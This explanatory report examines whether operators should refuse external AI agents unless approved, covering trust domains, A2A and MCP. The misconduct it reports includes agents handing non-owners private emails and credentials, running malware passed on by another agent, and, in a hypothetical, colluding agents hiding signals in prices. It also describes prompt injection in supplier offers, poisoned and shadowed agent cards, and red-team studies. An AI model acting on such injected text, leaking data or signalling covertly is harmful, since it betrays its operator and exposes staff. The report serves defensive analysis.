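# Keeping external AI agents out unless the operator approves them: trust domains, admission and approval

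## Agents, operators and the ways agents reach one another

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions of its own, such as sending messages, querying databases, placing orders and calling other programs. Many organisations now run several agents, and the agents of different organisations have begun to deal with one another directly. Each organisation therefore has to decide which outside agents may reach its own. It can admit any agent that follows the common protocol, let messages in and screen them, or refuse every outside agent until someone with the authority to do so has approved the contact. Most of the difficulty with the last policy is in defining which agents are outside, what counts as contact, who has authority and what counts as approval.

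### Operators, users and platform suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that orders parts, a stock agent that tracks the warehouse, and a payroll agent that pays the staff. A ball-bearing supplier's sales agent contacts the purchasing agent with an offer.

The manufacturer is the operator of its three agents because it runs them and sets their rules. A user is someone who gives an agent a task, such as a buyer on the manufacturer's staff who tells the purchasing agent to find 4,000 bearings by Friday. The cloud company that provides the language model and the servers is the platform supplier. To the manufacturer, its own agents are internal agents and the bearing supplier's sales agent is an external agent. The line between them is the edge of the manufacturer's trust domain, which is roughly everything that one authority governs under one policy.

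Any of these parties could let the sales agent in. The buyer could paste the agent's address into a chat window, or the cloud company could switch on a feature that connects its customers' agents. The manufacturer could also decide, as a company, to deal with the supplier this way, and only in that case has the operator made the decision.

Published definitions do not always distinguish operators from cloud providers. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) defines an "agent service operator" as the entity responsible for operating the software in which an agent runs, or the gateway in front of it, and its examples include cloud providers. It requires an agent's credentials to identify both the agent and its principal, the user or service on whose behalf it acts. The sales agent should therefore be able to prove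 which agent it is and whom it is calling for. The text is an Internet-Draft, a non-binding working document submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, and it expires on 16 September 2026.

### How one agent finds and calls another

Agents built by different companies need a shared format to exchange anything. Google launched an open standard for this, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. In A2A, the agent that makes a request is the client and the agent that receives it is the server. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, reduces the standard to four objects: the agent card, which describes an agent; the message; the task, which is the unit of work; and the artifact, which is what the task produces.

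The agent card is a short structured text file that a server publishes about itself. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give a name, a description, the addresses at which the agent takes requests, a list of its skills and some technical fields. The card can also state what authentication the agent demands of callers and name the organisation behind the agent, but both are optional.

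A client can find a card by looking at a fixed location on the organisation's web domain, searching a catalogue of agents, or using an address configured in advance. A sales agent needs only the manufacturer's domain name to find the card at the fixed location.

In the example, the sales agent fetches the purchasing agent's card and finds a skill for receiving quotations. It obtains the credentials that the card requires, outside the protocol, and sends a message with its offer. The purchasing agent either answers at once or opens a task, with an identifier and a state that the sales agent can follow. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, but it may pause first if the purchasing agent needs more information or an authorisation that it lacks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, advertises in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that agents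 do this "without a human brokering the handoff". A rule that requires approval involves a human again, at least before the first contact.

The manufacturer learns little about the visiting sales agent. Ghumare stresses that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so a client cannot see the server's tools, memory, model or plans. Only servers have to publish a card, so the sales agent can read the manufacturer's card but may have none of its own. The manufacturer therefore has to judge the sales agent by its credentials and by what it sends.

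Agents reach their tools and data through another standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists resources, prompts and tools as what an MCP server can offer. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent hands work to another. A single request often involves both. For example, the purchasing agent receives the bearing offer over A2A, then checks warehouse levels through MCP before it replies. An outside agent's message can therefore trigger activity deep inside the manufacturer's systems, even though that agent never accesses them directly.

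A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* notes that agent cards may include the addresses of internal agents and descriptions of sensitive skills, and it recommends access controls on the card itself. Ghumare, however, notes that new clients cannot discover an agent if they need a token to fetch its card. A2A allows a compromise, in which a server shows a basic card to everyone and an extended one to authenticated callers. Being easy to discover matters less to an operator that plans to refuse unknown agents anyway, which strengthens the case for a sparse public card, but the operator still needs a way for new suppliers to request admission.

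### Identity, permission and injected instructions

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. The A2A Protocol specification requires a server to authenticate every request according to the requirements the server has declared, but leaves authorisation to whoever builds the server. Two manufacturers can therefore both comply with A2A even if one serves every authenticated caller and the other refuses all callers from outside the company.

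Requiring a login may not keep many callers out, either. One example in the specification shows a card that accepts sign-in through Google accounts. A server that admitted everyone who could sign in that way would have each caller's account name but would turn almost no one away.

Default refusal is an authorisation policy under which the operator blocks contact unless an approval covers it. Operators usually implement it with an allowlist of the agents, accounts or organisations they permit to make contact, and refuse all others. With a blocklist, the operator lists those it refuses and admits everyone else. A sales agent from a firm that the manufacturer has never heard of would therefore get past a blocklist but not an allowlist.

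Existing designs come close to this rule without quite stating it. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes a design in which administrators write rules that allow or deny particular tools and can add a "Needs Approval" flag. When an agent's call triggers that flag, the software halts the call and sends a notification to a person's device, showing the caller, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. These rules apply to the calling agent and govern which tools it may use, which is narrower than governing whether an unknown agent may make contact at all. The framework from King and colleagues comes closer. At the boundary between two domains, neither side assumes that the other's credentials are valid until the two have explicitly established trust. But software could establish that trust through an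 automatic check, so requiring a person to decide is an addition to their framework.

Even when an operator knows who is calling and limits what the caller may request, the caller can still send a prompt injection. This is text that an agent reads as data but that causes it to follow instructions its operator never gave. Language models are vulnerable to it because they receive both instructions and data as text. Suppose the bearing offer contains a line telling the purchasing agent to ask the payroll agent for the names and salaries of the purchasing staff and to attach them to the order. If the purchasing agent complies, the supplier has reached the payroll agent through it.

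Hostile text can also reach an agent through an agent card. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare (2026) reports two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has named. In "context poisoning", the descriptions and example prompts on a card carry injected instructions to any agent that reads it. In "shadowing", a card imitates a trusted one but changes the address, so that work goes to the wrong place. Both attacks could affect the manufacturer when its purchasing agent looks for suppliers, and a poisoned card can influence that agent before it has sent anyone a task. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, which exposes a forged address but doesn't protect against hostile instructions written by the signer. The operator must still decide separately whether to trust the signer.

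Some leaks happen without injection. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, describe a hypothetical outside contractor who asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the research department, then asks its human-resources agent who the highest-paid person there is. Each answer looks harmless, but together they disclose one person's pay. The authors report that earlier work gives partial evidence for two of their seven challenges and none for the other five, including this one. The scenario is still hard to dismiss because it takes only two permitted questions.

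### Why the question is recent

In early deployments, one operator usually controlled all the agents, along with their identities, policies and logs. King and colleagues accept that a company's private arrangements may be good enough in that setting. Security research has likewise mostly dealt with single agents, or with groups of agents inside one organisation under a common policy, according to Ko and colleagues. When agents belong to different companies, there is no common policy, each company keeps its own logs, and an agent may serve its owner's interests at the expense of the joint task.

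The difficulty of connecting agents also helped keep outside agents out. Before A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, engineers had to write custom code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks, and start again with every new vendor. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) also reports that common protocols are meant to spare businesses this work. But as long as connecting to a supplier took weeks of somebody's time, the supplier's agent could not make contact unless someone had chosen to build the connection. Companies therefore kept outside agents away by default, without ever adopting a policy to do so, and a standard that removes the work also removes that default protection.

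Credentials have also become easier to set up. In the older procedure that AGNTCY describes, someone who wants an agent to call a partner's agent must first register it with the partner's login system, then exchange a secret and keep it safe, and repeat this for each partner and each agent. A newer proposal lets an agent identify itself, without prior registration, by a web address that the partner's system can look up. The July 2026 revision of MCP already recommends this where the parties have no earlier arrangement. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces that revision, reports that implementers still spend most of their integration time on authorisation. But setup is getting easier, so an operator that relied on that difficulty to keep external agents out now has to choose an explicit rule for admitting them.

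Google gave the A2A standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and a competing protocol from IBM merged into it that August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, up from more than 50 a year before.

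That figure counts backers and does not measure how often one company's agents contact another's. A company can also use A2A entirely internally. Eon, a cloud data company, says in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that it adopted the protocol to connect parts of its own assistant. Phones provide better evidence of contact between companies. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to integrate over A2A with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that an assistant can start a message or a call in another company's app. The foundation's account mentions "dual authorization" for these interactions, which suggests that the companies did not consider a shared protocol sufficient permission.

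### The rule and its four questions

Under the rule studied here, an operator's agents have no contact with an external agent unless an authorised person has approved that contact and the approval still covers it. The rule raises four questions in the case of the manufacturer and the bearing supplier.

1. Whose domain? The sales agent looks plainly external. It is less plain where to put an agent that belongs to the manufacturer's own subsidiary, or a contractor's agent that runs inside the manufacturer's cloud account.
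2. Which contacts? A message from the sales agent surely counts. The purchasing agent might also read the supplier's card, place the call itself, or open a document that the sales agent wrote.
3. Whose approval? The buyer wants the bearings by Friday, the head of purchasing holds the budget, and the security team knows the risks. Someone may also propose that another agent decide.
4. How far and how long? An approval for one quotation on Monday might or might not extend to the stock agent on Tuesday, to a haulage firm's agent that the sales agent brings in, or to a new version of the sales agent next spring. A2A gives no answer. An agent can pause a task to request authorisation, but, as AGNTCY points out, the specification expressly declines to define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it.

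## The argument for refusing external agents by default

Refusing external agents by default keeps out useful agents as well as harmful ones, so an operator needs a reason to do it. The usual reason is security, and the argument has four premises.

1. An outsider's messages can lead the agent that reads them to act against its operator's wishes.
2. The outsider serves another party's interests, and the operator can neither inspect nor correct it.
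3. Once an outsider has misled one internal agent, other internal agents tend to believe that agent.
4. Filters on message content miss some attacks.

Therefore the operator should refuse contact from external agents unless someone with authority has approved it.

In the bearing offer example, an injected line tells the purchasing agent to ask the payroll agent for salaries. If a filter lets the message through as an ordinary offer, the example involves all four premises. Agents "believe" one another here only in the sense that they act on one another's messages. Researchers have tested experimentally whether outsiders can steer agents and whether agents believe one another, but the support for the other two premises is mostly theoretical.

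### Outsiders can steer an agent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging channels, files and a computer's command line. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who configured it and controlled its permissions, much as an operator would. People other than an agent's owner could also write to it, by email or on a shared chat server.

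The agents did most of what these non-owners asked. The two Claude agents listed directories, created and transferred files and disclosed potentially private emails, even when the request had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. One Kimi agent, told that time was running out, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the email that contained it.

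Some of the harm involved no secrets. One researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which model suppliers usually charge. Another researcher sent about ten emails with large attachments, which put the mail server out of service.

The agents also refused many requests. One rejected more than 14 variations of a message that falsely claimed administrative authority, and others refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and did not estimate how often attacks succeed, so their results show that agents running on early-2026 models can obey outsiders, but not how often they do.

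Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, report tests of OpenClaw agents at Okta, which sells identity and access controls and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In one test, they asked an agent to complete an enquiry form on the website of a fictitious pie business. The form asked for an email address, and the agent typed in every credential it held, including passwords and access keys, although nobody had tried to trick it. The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, which its makers designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is a poor guide to mainstream models. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 gave up a Wi-Fi password and a login token, but in those tests the attacker already controlled the chat channel through which the owner gave instructions, a much stronger position than a supplier's sales agent would have. Kirk and Daly describe single tests and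 give no success rates.

A bigger gap between this evidence and the premise is that the outsiders were people, or in one case a web form, and none was an external agent. Extending the evidence to agents seems safe enough, because a language model receives text either way and an agent can send more of it. But for the same reason, refusing external agents removes only part of the danger. If the manufacturer blocks the sales agent but still lets its purchasing agent read suppliers' emails and web pages, the hostile line in the offer can arrive that way instead.

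The best objection is that newer models are better at resisting manipulation, and there is some evidence for this. Kirk and Daly found that agents on Claude models often detected malicious prompts, especially after repeated attempts, and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation*, a second-hand account of a test by the security company Varonis, reports that GPT-5.4 was stricter than Gemini 3.1 Pro about entering data on its own, but that social manipulation remained a problem with both. Operators can now use even newer models, which may well do better.

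Better resistance helps less, however, if outsiders can keep trying. Several researchers in *Agents of Chaos* failed to impersonate an agent's owner. Then one of them opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts, and the agent accepted the false name and obeyed. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the model resists 99.99% of attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. Sufficiently large improvements would therefore undermine the premise, at least where one success does little damage. Shapira and colleagues doubt that better engineering alone will produce such improvements, because they regard prompt injection as a consequence of how language models take in text. Their experiment does not test that judgement, which is about current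 designs.

An agent that recognises an unwelcome visitor may still be unable to get rid of it. One agent in the study announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, then replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute anyone, so according to the study, even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed. This is a reason to put the refusal in software that the agent does not control.

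### Outsiders have interests of their own

A supplier's sales agent obviously works for the supplier, but it is harder to know how much damage this divided interest can do. Ko and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading of conflicting incentives and goals, using the example of a hospital's diagnostic agent that works with a drug company's treatment agent. Both are supposed to find the best care for the patient, but the drug company also gains when the hospital buys its products. In the example, the drug company's agent poses as a senior medical director and issues invented guidelines, which lead the hospital's agent to prefer expensive medicines to equally effective generics.

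The bearing supplier's agent could also do milder harm without impersonating anyone. It could overstate a shortage, or leave out a cheaper part that would do the job. Human salespeople do this too, but human buyers have practice in allowing for it, whereas the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often did what the most insistent person in the conversation wanted.

A related problem arises when agents from several companies form a temporary team for one task and add members as they go. Ko and colleagues call this unvetted dynamic grouping. Security staff normally begin by listing a system's components and asking how each could fail, which they cannot do if the list changes while the system is running. A newcomer could leak data or sabotage the task from inside the group. Some existing frameworks scan a model for malware before loading it, but these scans raise false alarms and miss some malware.

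All of these attack examples are hypothetical, and both challenges are among the five for which the paper reports finding no evidence in earlier work. The examples show that such attacks are coherent and would be hard to stop with familiar controls, but they are not evidence that external agents have carried them out.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of systems with several agents, gives a more solid reason to control membership. Designers often claim that a group will reach a sound decision as long as malicious members stay below some fraction of the total, but this claim has little value if anyone can join. Suppose three of a group's ten agents are malicious and its voting method tolerates any fraction below one third. If the attacker adds one more agent, four of eleven members are malicious, which is over the limit. Yang and colleagues therefore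 regard such claims as incomplete unless admission and identity rules settle who counts as a member. Approval by a person is one such rule, but an automatic check that each company enters only one agent might work as well, so their point supports controlled admission in general.

The second half of the premise, that the operator cannot inspect or correct an outsider, is well supported. A2A hides an agent's model, tools and plans from the agents it deals with. *Agents of Chaos* describes an owner correcting their own agent. The agent had published people's names without their consent, and a researcher used that mistake to press it for one concession after another, until it had spent over an hour promising to leave its own chat server. When its owner told it that the server was the agent's own, it at once agreed to stay. The manufacturer can correct its purchasing agent in the same way, but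 if the supplier's agent goes wrong, the manufacturer can only complain to the supplier.

The strongest reply to the premise is that complaining to the supplier may be quite effective. Many external agents work for firms that have signed contracts, want repeat orders and would rather not end up in court. Companies already let suppliers into their buildings on this basis. But a contract binds the supplier and cannot stop a third party from hijacking the supplier's agent. It also works only if someone can establish what happened. Ko and colleagues imagine one company's financial agent altering a revenue forecast, which another company's trading agent then acts on. If the companies keep separate logs, auditors cannot trace the bad trade to its source.

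Still, it would be odd to treat a supplier of ten years like an anonymous caller. The contract is a good reason for the manufacturer to approve that supplier's agent, but not for it to admit agents from firms it has no agreement with.

### Agents believe one another

An operator can expose one agent to outsiders and keep the rest safe only if that agent, once misled, can't lead the others to do harm. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm spreads this way. They took 18 models available by July 2025 and tried to make agents built on them install malware on their own machines. The attacker wrote to the agent directly, hid instructions in a document that the agent consulted, or hid them in a document that one agent consulted so that it would pass a command to a second agent with access to the machine.

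The direct request worked on 17 of the 18 models (94.4%), the planted document on 15 (83.3%), and the request from another agent on all 18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had resisted the document, and Llama 4 had also resisted the direct request, but all three ran the command when another agent passed it on.

These percentages need careful interpretation because a model counted as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. The attacker had up to 18 tries per model, with six versions of the malicious prompt each run up to three times. The results for each prompt allow a finer comparison.

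| Model | Direct request | Planted document | Request from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 prompts | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | about 74% | about 58% | about 82% |

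Across all the models, requests from another agent succeeded only somewhat more often than direct requests. DeepSeek-R1 even resisted them better than direct ones. The large differences were in the models that were otherwise hardest to attack, so an operator that chose a cautious model for its safety would lose most of that advantage in this set-up.

The experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues do not quite establish their conclusion that models trust other agents more than they trust people. In the direct and document attacks, the model saw the command wrapped in urgent, odd-looking text meant to overcome its caution. The second agent in the pair saw only the bare command, and its instructions said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. It may have complied because it trusted the other agent, or only because the bare command looked less suspicious. Yang and colleagues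 warn that researchers can easily mistake a result obtained with several agents for an effect of the interaction between them, and ask for comparisons that remove only the interaction. In this case, a person would send the same bare command to the same agent under the same instructions.

In the experiment, a hostile text read by one agent led another to run malware. This outcome matters more to the argument for refusal than its cause does. Both agents belonged to one system, as the purchasing and payroll agents do, so the experiment fits the premise about spread quite closely. It did not test an external agent's request to an internal one.

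*Agents of Chaos* contains evidence both for and against refusing external agents by default. In one case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to keep a set of rules in an online document that he could edit. His later edits led the agent to remove people from the chat server and try to talk other agents into shutting down. The agent also sent the document to another agent without being asked. The paper does not describe any other agent shutting down as a result.

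In another case, a researcher asked the two Claude agents separately to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When they later compared notes, the one that had refused warned the other that the request resembled an attempt to probe their systems, and they settled on a more cautious policy. Agents that listen to each other can therefore spread warnings as well as mistakes. They can also make a weak check look strong, as happened when someone claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim after asking the supposedly compromised account, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation.

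The best answer to the premise is to limit what internal agents can do for one another. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash after replacing the second agent's access to the machine with a simple tool for checking network connections. The attack through a fellow agent failed on all three models, because the second agent took the network address it needed from the message and ignored the rest. The attack worked on all three again with a different tool, whose options included running other programs, so the restriction helps only if the tool can do no more than it appears to.

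Barriers between internal agents are a serious alternative to refusing external agents by default. If the payroll agent cannot take requests from the purchasing agent, a hostile offer cannot reach the salaries through the purchasing agent, whether the offer came from an external agent, a web page or a careless employee. Refusing external agents protects against only the first of these. But the purchasing agent must be able to order parts to be useful, and internal barriers do not prevent a hostile offer from causing the agent that reads it to misuse its own powers.

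### Filters miss some attacks

Instead of refusing external agents, an operator could accept messages from any agent and screen them. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that no filter can be perfect. Their proof assumes there is a perfect checker, which can tell whether any given agent will ever break its rules. For any computer program, one could build an agent that ignores everything outsiders say, simulates the program, and carries out a forbidden deletion if and only if the program finishes. The checker would label this agent unsafe if the program finishes and safe if it runs forever. It could therefore determine whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

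Shi and colleagues extend the reasoning to filters. A perfect filter would have to decide whether an arbitrary message makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, rules out a general method for answering such questions about what a program does.

The proof is less damaging to filters than it sounds. It assumes an agent with unlimited memory and time. If an agent always stops after a fixed number of steps, a checker could in principle run every step and see what the agent does. More importantly, the proof rules out a filter that is right about every message, but not one that blocks every attack along with some harmless messages. A filter that rejects everything would do this, and default refusal is close to that extreme. The theorem also does not show how often a practical filter fails, which is what an operator would want to know.

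Filters can miss harmful requests that look ordinary. In *Agents of Chaos*, the person who obtained 124 emails asked for a list in a convenient format, and a filter looking for hostile instructions would have found little to flag. A contractor who works out one employee's salary from two permitted questions would also get past a filter that judges each message separately. Ko and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two colluding agents signal to each other through the number of decimal places in a price, while each purchase order is valid on its own.

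Yang and colleagues' survey of 197 works gives a discouraging account of research on defences. Of these works, 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations, and the other 82 were newer and less established. Yang and colleagues also audited 44 works that evaluate multi-agent systems or provide benchmarks for them. They found that researchers still lack comparable measures, good ways to isolate the effect of interaction, and tests of open systems, in which agents come and go. They identify two main difficulties for defences: blocking an attack's whole path and recovering afterwards. An operator choosing a filter for messages from unknown agents would find few relevant test results. The advantage of default refusal over a good filter also needs testing in open systems.

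Where little is at stake, imperfect filters may be good enough. Shi and colleagues offer a way to think about this, which they call the safety margin ratio:

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

T_B is the trust that the information behind an action deserves, T_I is the trust in the agent's intention, and R_P is the harm that the action could do. The agent acts alone if the ratio T_B × T_I / R_P is above a high threshold, and asks a person if it is between that and a low threshold. Below the low threshold, the system blocks the action. Suppose the manufacturer gives the sales agent's offer a trust of 0.5 and its own agent's intention a trust of 0.8. If replying with the warehouse's opening hours has an R_P of 0.1, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If paying a deposit has an R_P of 0.8, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. With thresholds of 1 and 2, the agent would send the opening hours and the system would block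 the payment.

The numbers in this example are invented, and an operator would have trouble finding better ones for an agent it has never dealt with. The structure is still useful because it makes the response depend on the action as well as the sender. According to Shi and colleagues, most existing defences focus on what an agent reads or intends and neglect the point at which the system grants permission to act.

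### How much refusal the evidence justifies

Even if all four premises were certain, they would establish only that contact with external agents is risky. To justify refusing those agents unless they are approved, the operator also has to assume that an approver can pick out safer contacts and that the risk outweighs what strangers' agents could contribute.

An approver has some advantages over a filter. The head of purchasing can check that the supplier exists, that it has signed a contract and that the company needs the bearings. These checks don't show how the supplier's agent works, and an approved agent can still send a harmful message, by design or because someone has hijacked it. Yang and colleagues note that an input may be safe when it enters a system and become harmful later, as other agents store it or act on it. Approval mainly reduces the number of parties that can make attempts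 and ensures that the operator knows whom to hold responsible. In the earlier calculation, it lowers the number of attempts but not their success rate.

The value of that reduction depends on what the internal agent can reach. Kirk and Daly draw a different lesson from their tests, which is to limit agents' access in the first place: "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." This seems right for an agent that holds no secrets and cannot spend money or instruct other agents, and the argument for refusing outsiders is weak in that case. The argument is strong for an agent that holds confidential data or credentials, can take actions that are hard to reverse, or can pass requests to another agent that does either. A single successful attack on such an agent may do serious harm, current models have failed in tests, and operators have no good measurements to show that a filter is enough.

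The manufacturer could therefore block all external agents from the payroll agent, let only approved suppliers' agents reach the purchasing agent, and still limit what each approved agent can do. For unknown suppliers, it could run a separate agent with access only to the public parts list. That agent must not forward the messages it receives to the purchasing agent, because text from unknown suppliers would then still reach it. It could instead pass on a few fixed fields, such as a company name, a part number and a price, for someone in purchasing to read.

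## What a trust domain is and where its edge can be drawn

The manufacturer has to decide which agents are external before it can keep them away from its payroll agent. The software that checks messages also needs a test for this that doesn't require reading contracts.

### Governance and signing keys

A draft by King, Ramdhany and Liu defines a trust domain as a bounded scope of policy and governance, in which agents, gateways, identities and credentials come under "common administrative control or federated trust agreements". Its edge can follow a network, an application, a family of protocols or a combination of these. Using the same protocol doesn't put two agents in the same domain. Each domain must specify the keys it uses to check agents' credentials (its trust anchors), which credentials it accepts, how it issues and revokes them, and what records it keeps of dealings with other domains.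 The three submitted the draft as individuals, and its first version was still the only one in July 2026.

The phrase "federated trust agreements" could make the definition too broad. If the manufacturer and the bearing supplier agreed to recognise each other's credentials, the two companies could count as one trust domain. The sales agent would then become internal, and default refusal would stop applying to it. King and colleagues probably don't intend this, because when they describe work that crosses several domains, each domain still enforces its own policy on incoming requests. It is clearer to treat federation as a relation between domains and leave it out of the definition.

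*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which two organisations share only the public keys they need to check each other's certificates. Each issues certificates only to its own agents, keeps its own policy and log, and can revoke the other organisation.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) defines a trust domain by who controls it. One authority governs the domain's keys, policies, credentials, runtime controls and records, and can change any of them without another domain's approval. An agent is therefore internal if the manufacturer could rewrite its instructions, cancel its credentials and read its logs without anyone else's consent. A manager could check this, although Li and Xia's work is purely conceptual and they built no prototype.

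Software at the edge of the domain can't answer that question, though, so it needs something it can verify in each message. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, or SPIFFE, is an open standard that gives programs identities other programs can check. It defines a trust domain as a set of names backed by an issuing authority with its own signing keys. The purchasing agent's name would have one part for the manufacturer's domain and another for the agent. The issuing authority signs a document, usually a certificate, that links this name to a secret key held by the agent. Another program can check the signature with the authority's public key and read the name to see which domain the agent belongs to.

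The agents that the operator governs should be inside the trust domain, but the keys show which agents the issuing authority has let in. These two groups match only if the authority issues identities to exactly the agents that the operator governs.

### Five places to draw the edge

The operator could count every agent in its cloud account as internal. An account holds a cloud customer's programs, data and permissions, so the platform already knows which account each agent runs in. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a tool from Amazon's cloud business that uses this kind of edge. The customer chooses an account, or an organisation of several accounts, as its "zone of trust", and the tool reports any access granted to outsiders. If the customer chooses a single account, the tool also reports access from the same company's other accounts, according to AWS re:Post, a help site for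 AWS customers. An account edge would likewise exclude the manufacturer's stock agent if it ran in a second account, and would include any guest whose software the manufacturer hosts.

Drawing the edge around the whole organisation brings the second account back in. If "organisation" means a group of cloud accounts, the check is just as easy, but the guests are still included. Defining it by legal ownership excludes the guests, but ownership is much harder for software to verify. An agent card need not name a company, and SPIFFE domain names are self-registered, so no authority confirms that a name belongs to a particular legal entity. An edge based on ownership also includes subsidiaries that make their own rules, and excludes an agent that the manufacturer leases but fully controls.

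A network edge is simple because the operator only checks where a message comes from. It was more useful when a company's staff and machines were all in its own buildings. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards agency NIST, no longer treats network location as the main component of security. Remote staff, personal devices and cloud services now lie outside a company's own network, and a later NIST guide is meant to help companies give staff and partners secure access from any place and any device. A network edge would exclude the manufacturer's own agent if it ran in an outside cloud, but include a visitor's laptop on the office wireless network.

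If the edge is a signing root, an agent is internal when its certificate traces back to the operator's main signing key. Software can check this reliably, and an outsider can't forge the certificate without the key. But the signature proves only that the issuing authority signed the certificate, so if the manufacturer automatically issues certificates to everything in its cloud account, its guests get them too. This edge also wrongly excludes the operator's own agents if they have no certificate yet or their certificates come from another root, as may happen after a merger.

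SPIFFE advises against sharing one root among several domains, which can cause a less obvious error. Suppose the manufacturer uses the same root for its test agents and its working agents. The program that checks identities accepts any certificate from that root and leaves the domain name to be checked by the program that checks permissions. The second program doesn't check the name either, because it was designed as if the first had already done so. Since every signature is valid, a test agent then passes as a working one.

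Signing roots are little help when an agent comes from an organisation the server has never dealt with. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists how a server should evaluate claims about such an agent as an open research problem. Software that refuses agents by default can turn it away, but the person asked to approve it still has to work out how to evaluate those claims.

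The last candidate is an allowlist. In May 2026 six security agencies from five countries published joint advice on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agencies recommend that organisations keep a registry of trusted third-party components and use only those. An operator could list agents in the same way, but the list would wrongly exclude any internal agent that nobody had recorded, and there may be many. TechInformed reports that 82% of enterprises in a survey commissioned by the company Token Security had unknown AI agents in their systems. The figure doesn't separate forgotten company agents from ones that staff brought in themselves.

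A more basic objection is that an allowlist records admission, which is different from membership. Suppose the manufacturer approves the sales agent for one quotation. If being on the list made an agent internal, the sales agent would be inside the domain, where default refusal doesn't apply, and the limit of one quotation would have no effect. The operator therefore needs separate lists of the agents it governs and the external agents it has admitted.

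### Six hard cases

The five edges lead to different answers in awkward cases, but only if the facts of each case are fixed. Suppose the following about the manufacturer.

1. A maintenance contractor runs a scheduling agent in the manufacturer's cloud account and writes its instructions. The agent received a certificate automatically, and the head of maintenance put it on the allowlist.
2. The manufacturer rents accounting software with an agent built in. The vendor runs the agent on its own servers and decides what it does. The manufacturer put it on the allowlist when it bought the subscription.
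3. A buyer runs a personal OpenClaw agent on a laptop connected to the office network. Nobody has approved it.
4. A subsidiary runs a stock agent under its own security team, with its own account and signing root, but on the parent company's network. Nobody has put it on the allowlist.
5. The manufacturer's purchasing agent has read a hostile offer and is following the instructions in it.
6. The bearing supplier's sales agent uses the same language model as the purchasing agent. Nobody has approved it.

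In the table, "organisation" means legal ownership, and the second column applies Li and Xia's test. "In" and "out" show whether each edge places the agent inside or outside the trust domain.

| Agent | By governance | Account | Organisation | Network | Signing root | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's agent in the operator's account | External | In (wrong) | Out | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In (wrong) |
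| Vendor's agent in a rented product | External | Out | Out | Out | Out | In (wrong) |
| Employee's personal agent | External | Out | Out | In (wrong) | Out | Out |
| Subsidiary's agent | External | Out | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | Out | Out |
| Misled internal agent | Internal | In | In | In | In | In |
| Another company's agent on the same model | External | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

The network edge does worst, with three errors. The account, organisation and signing-root edges have one error each, but this set of agents favours narrow edges because five of the six belong outside. The account edge would be much less accurate for a company whose own agents are spread over many accounts.

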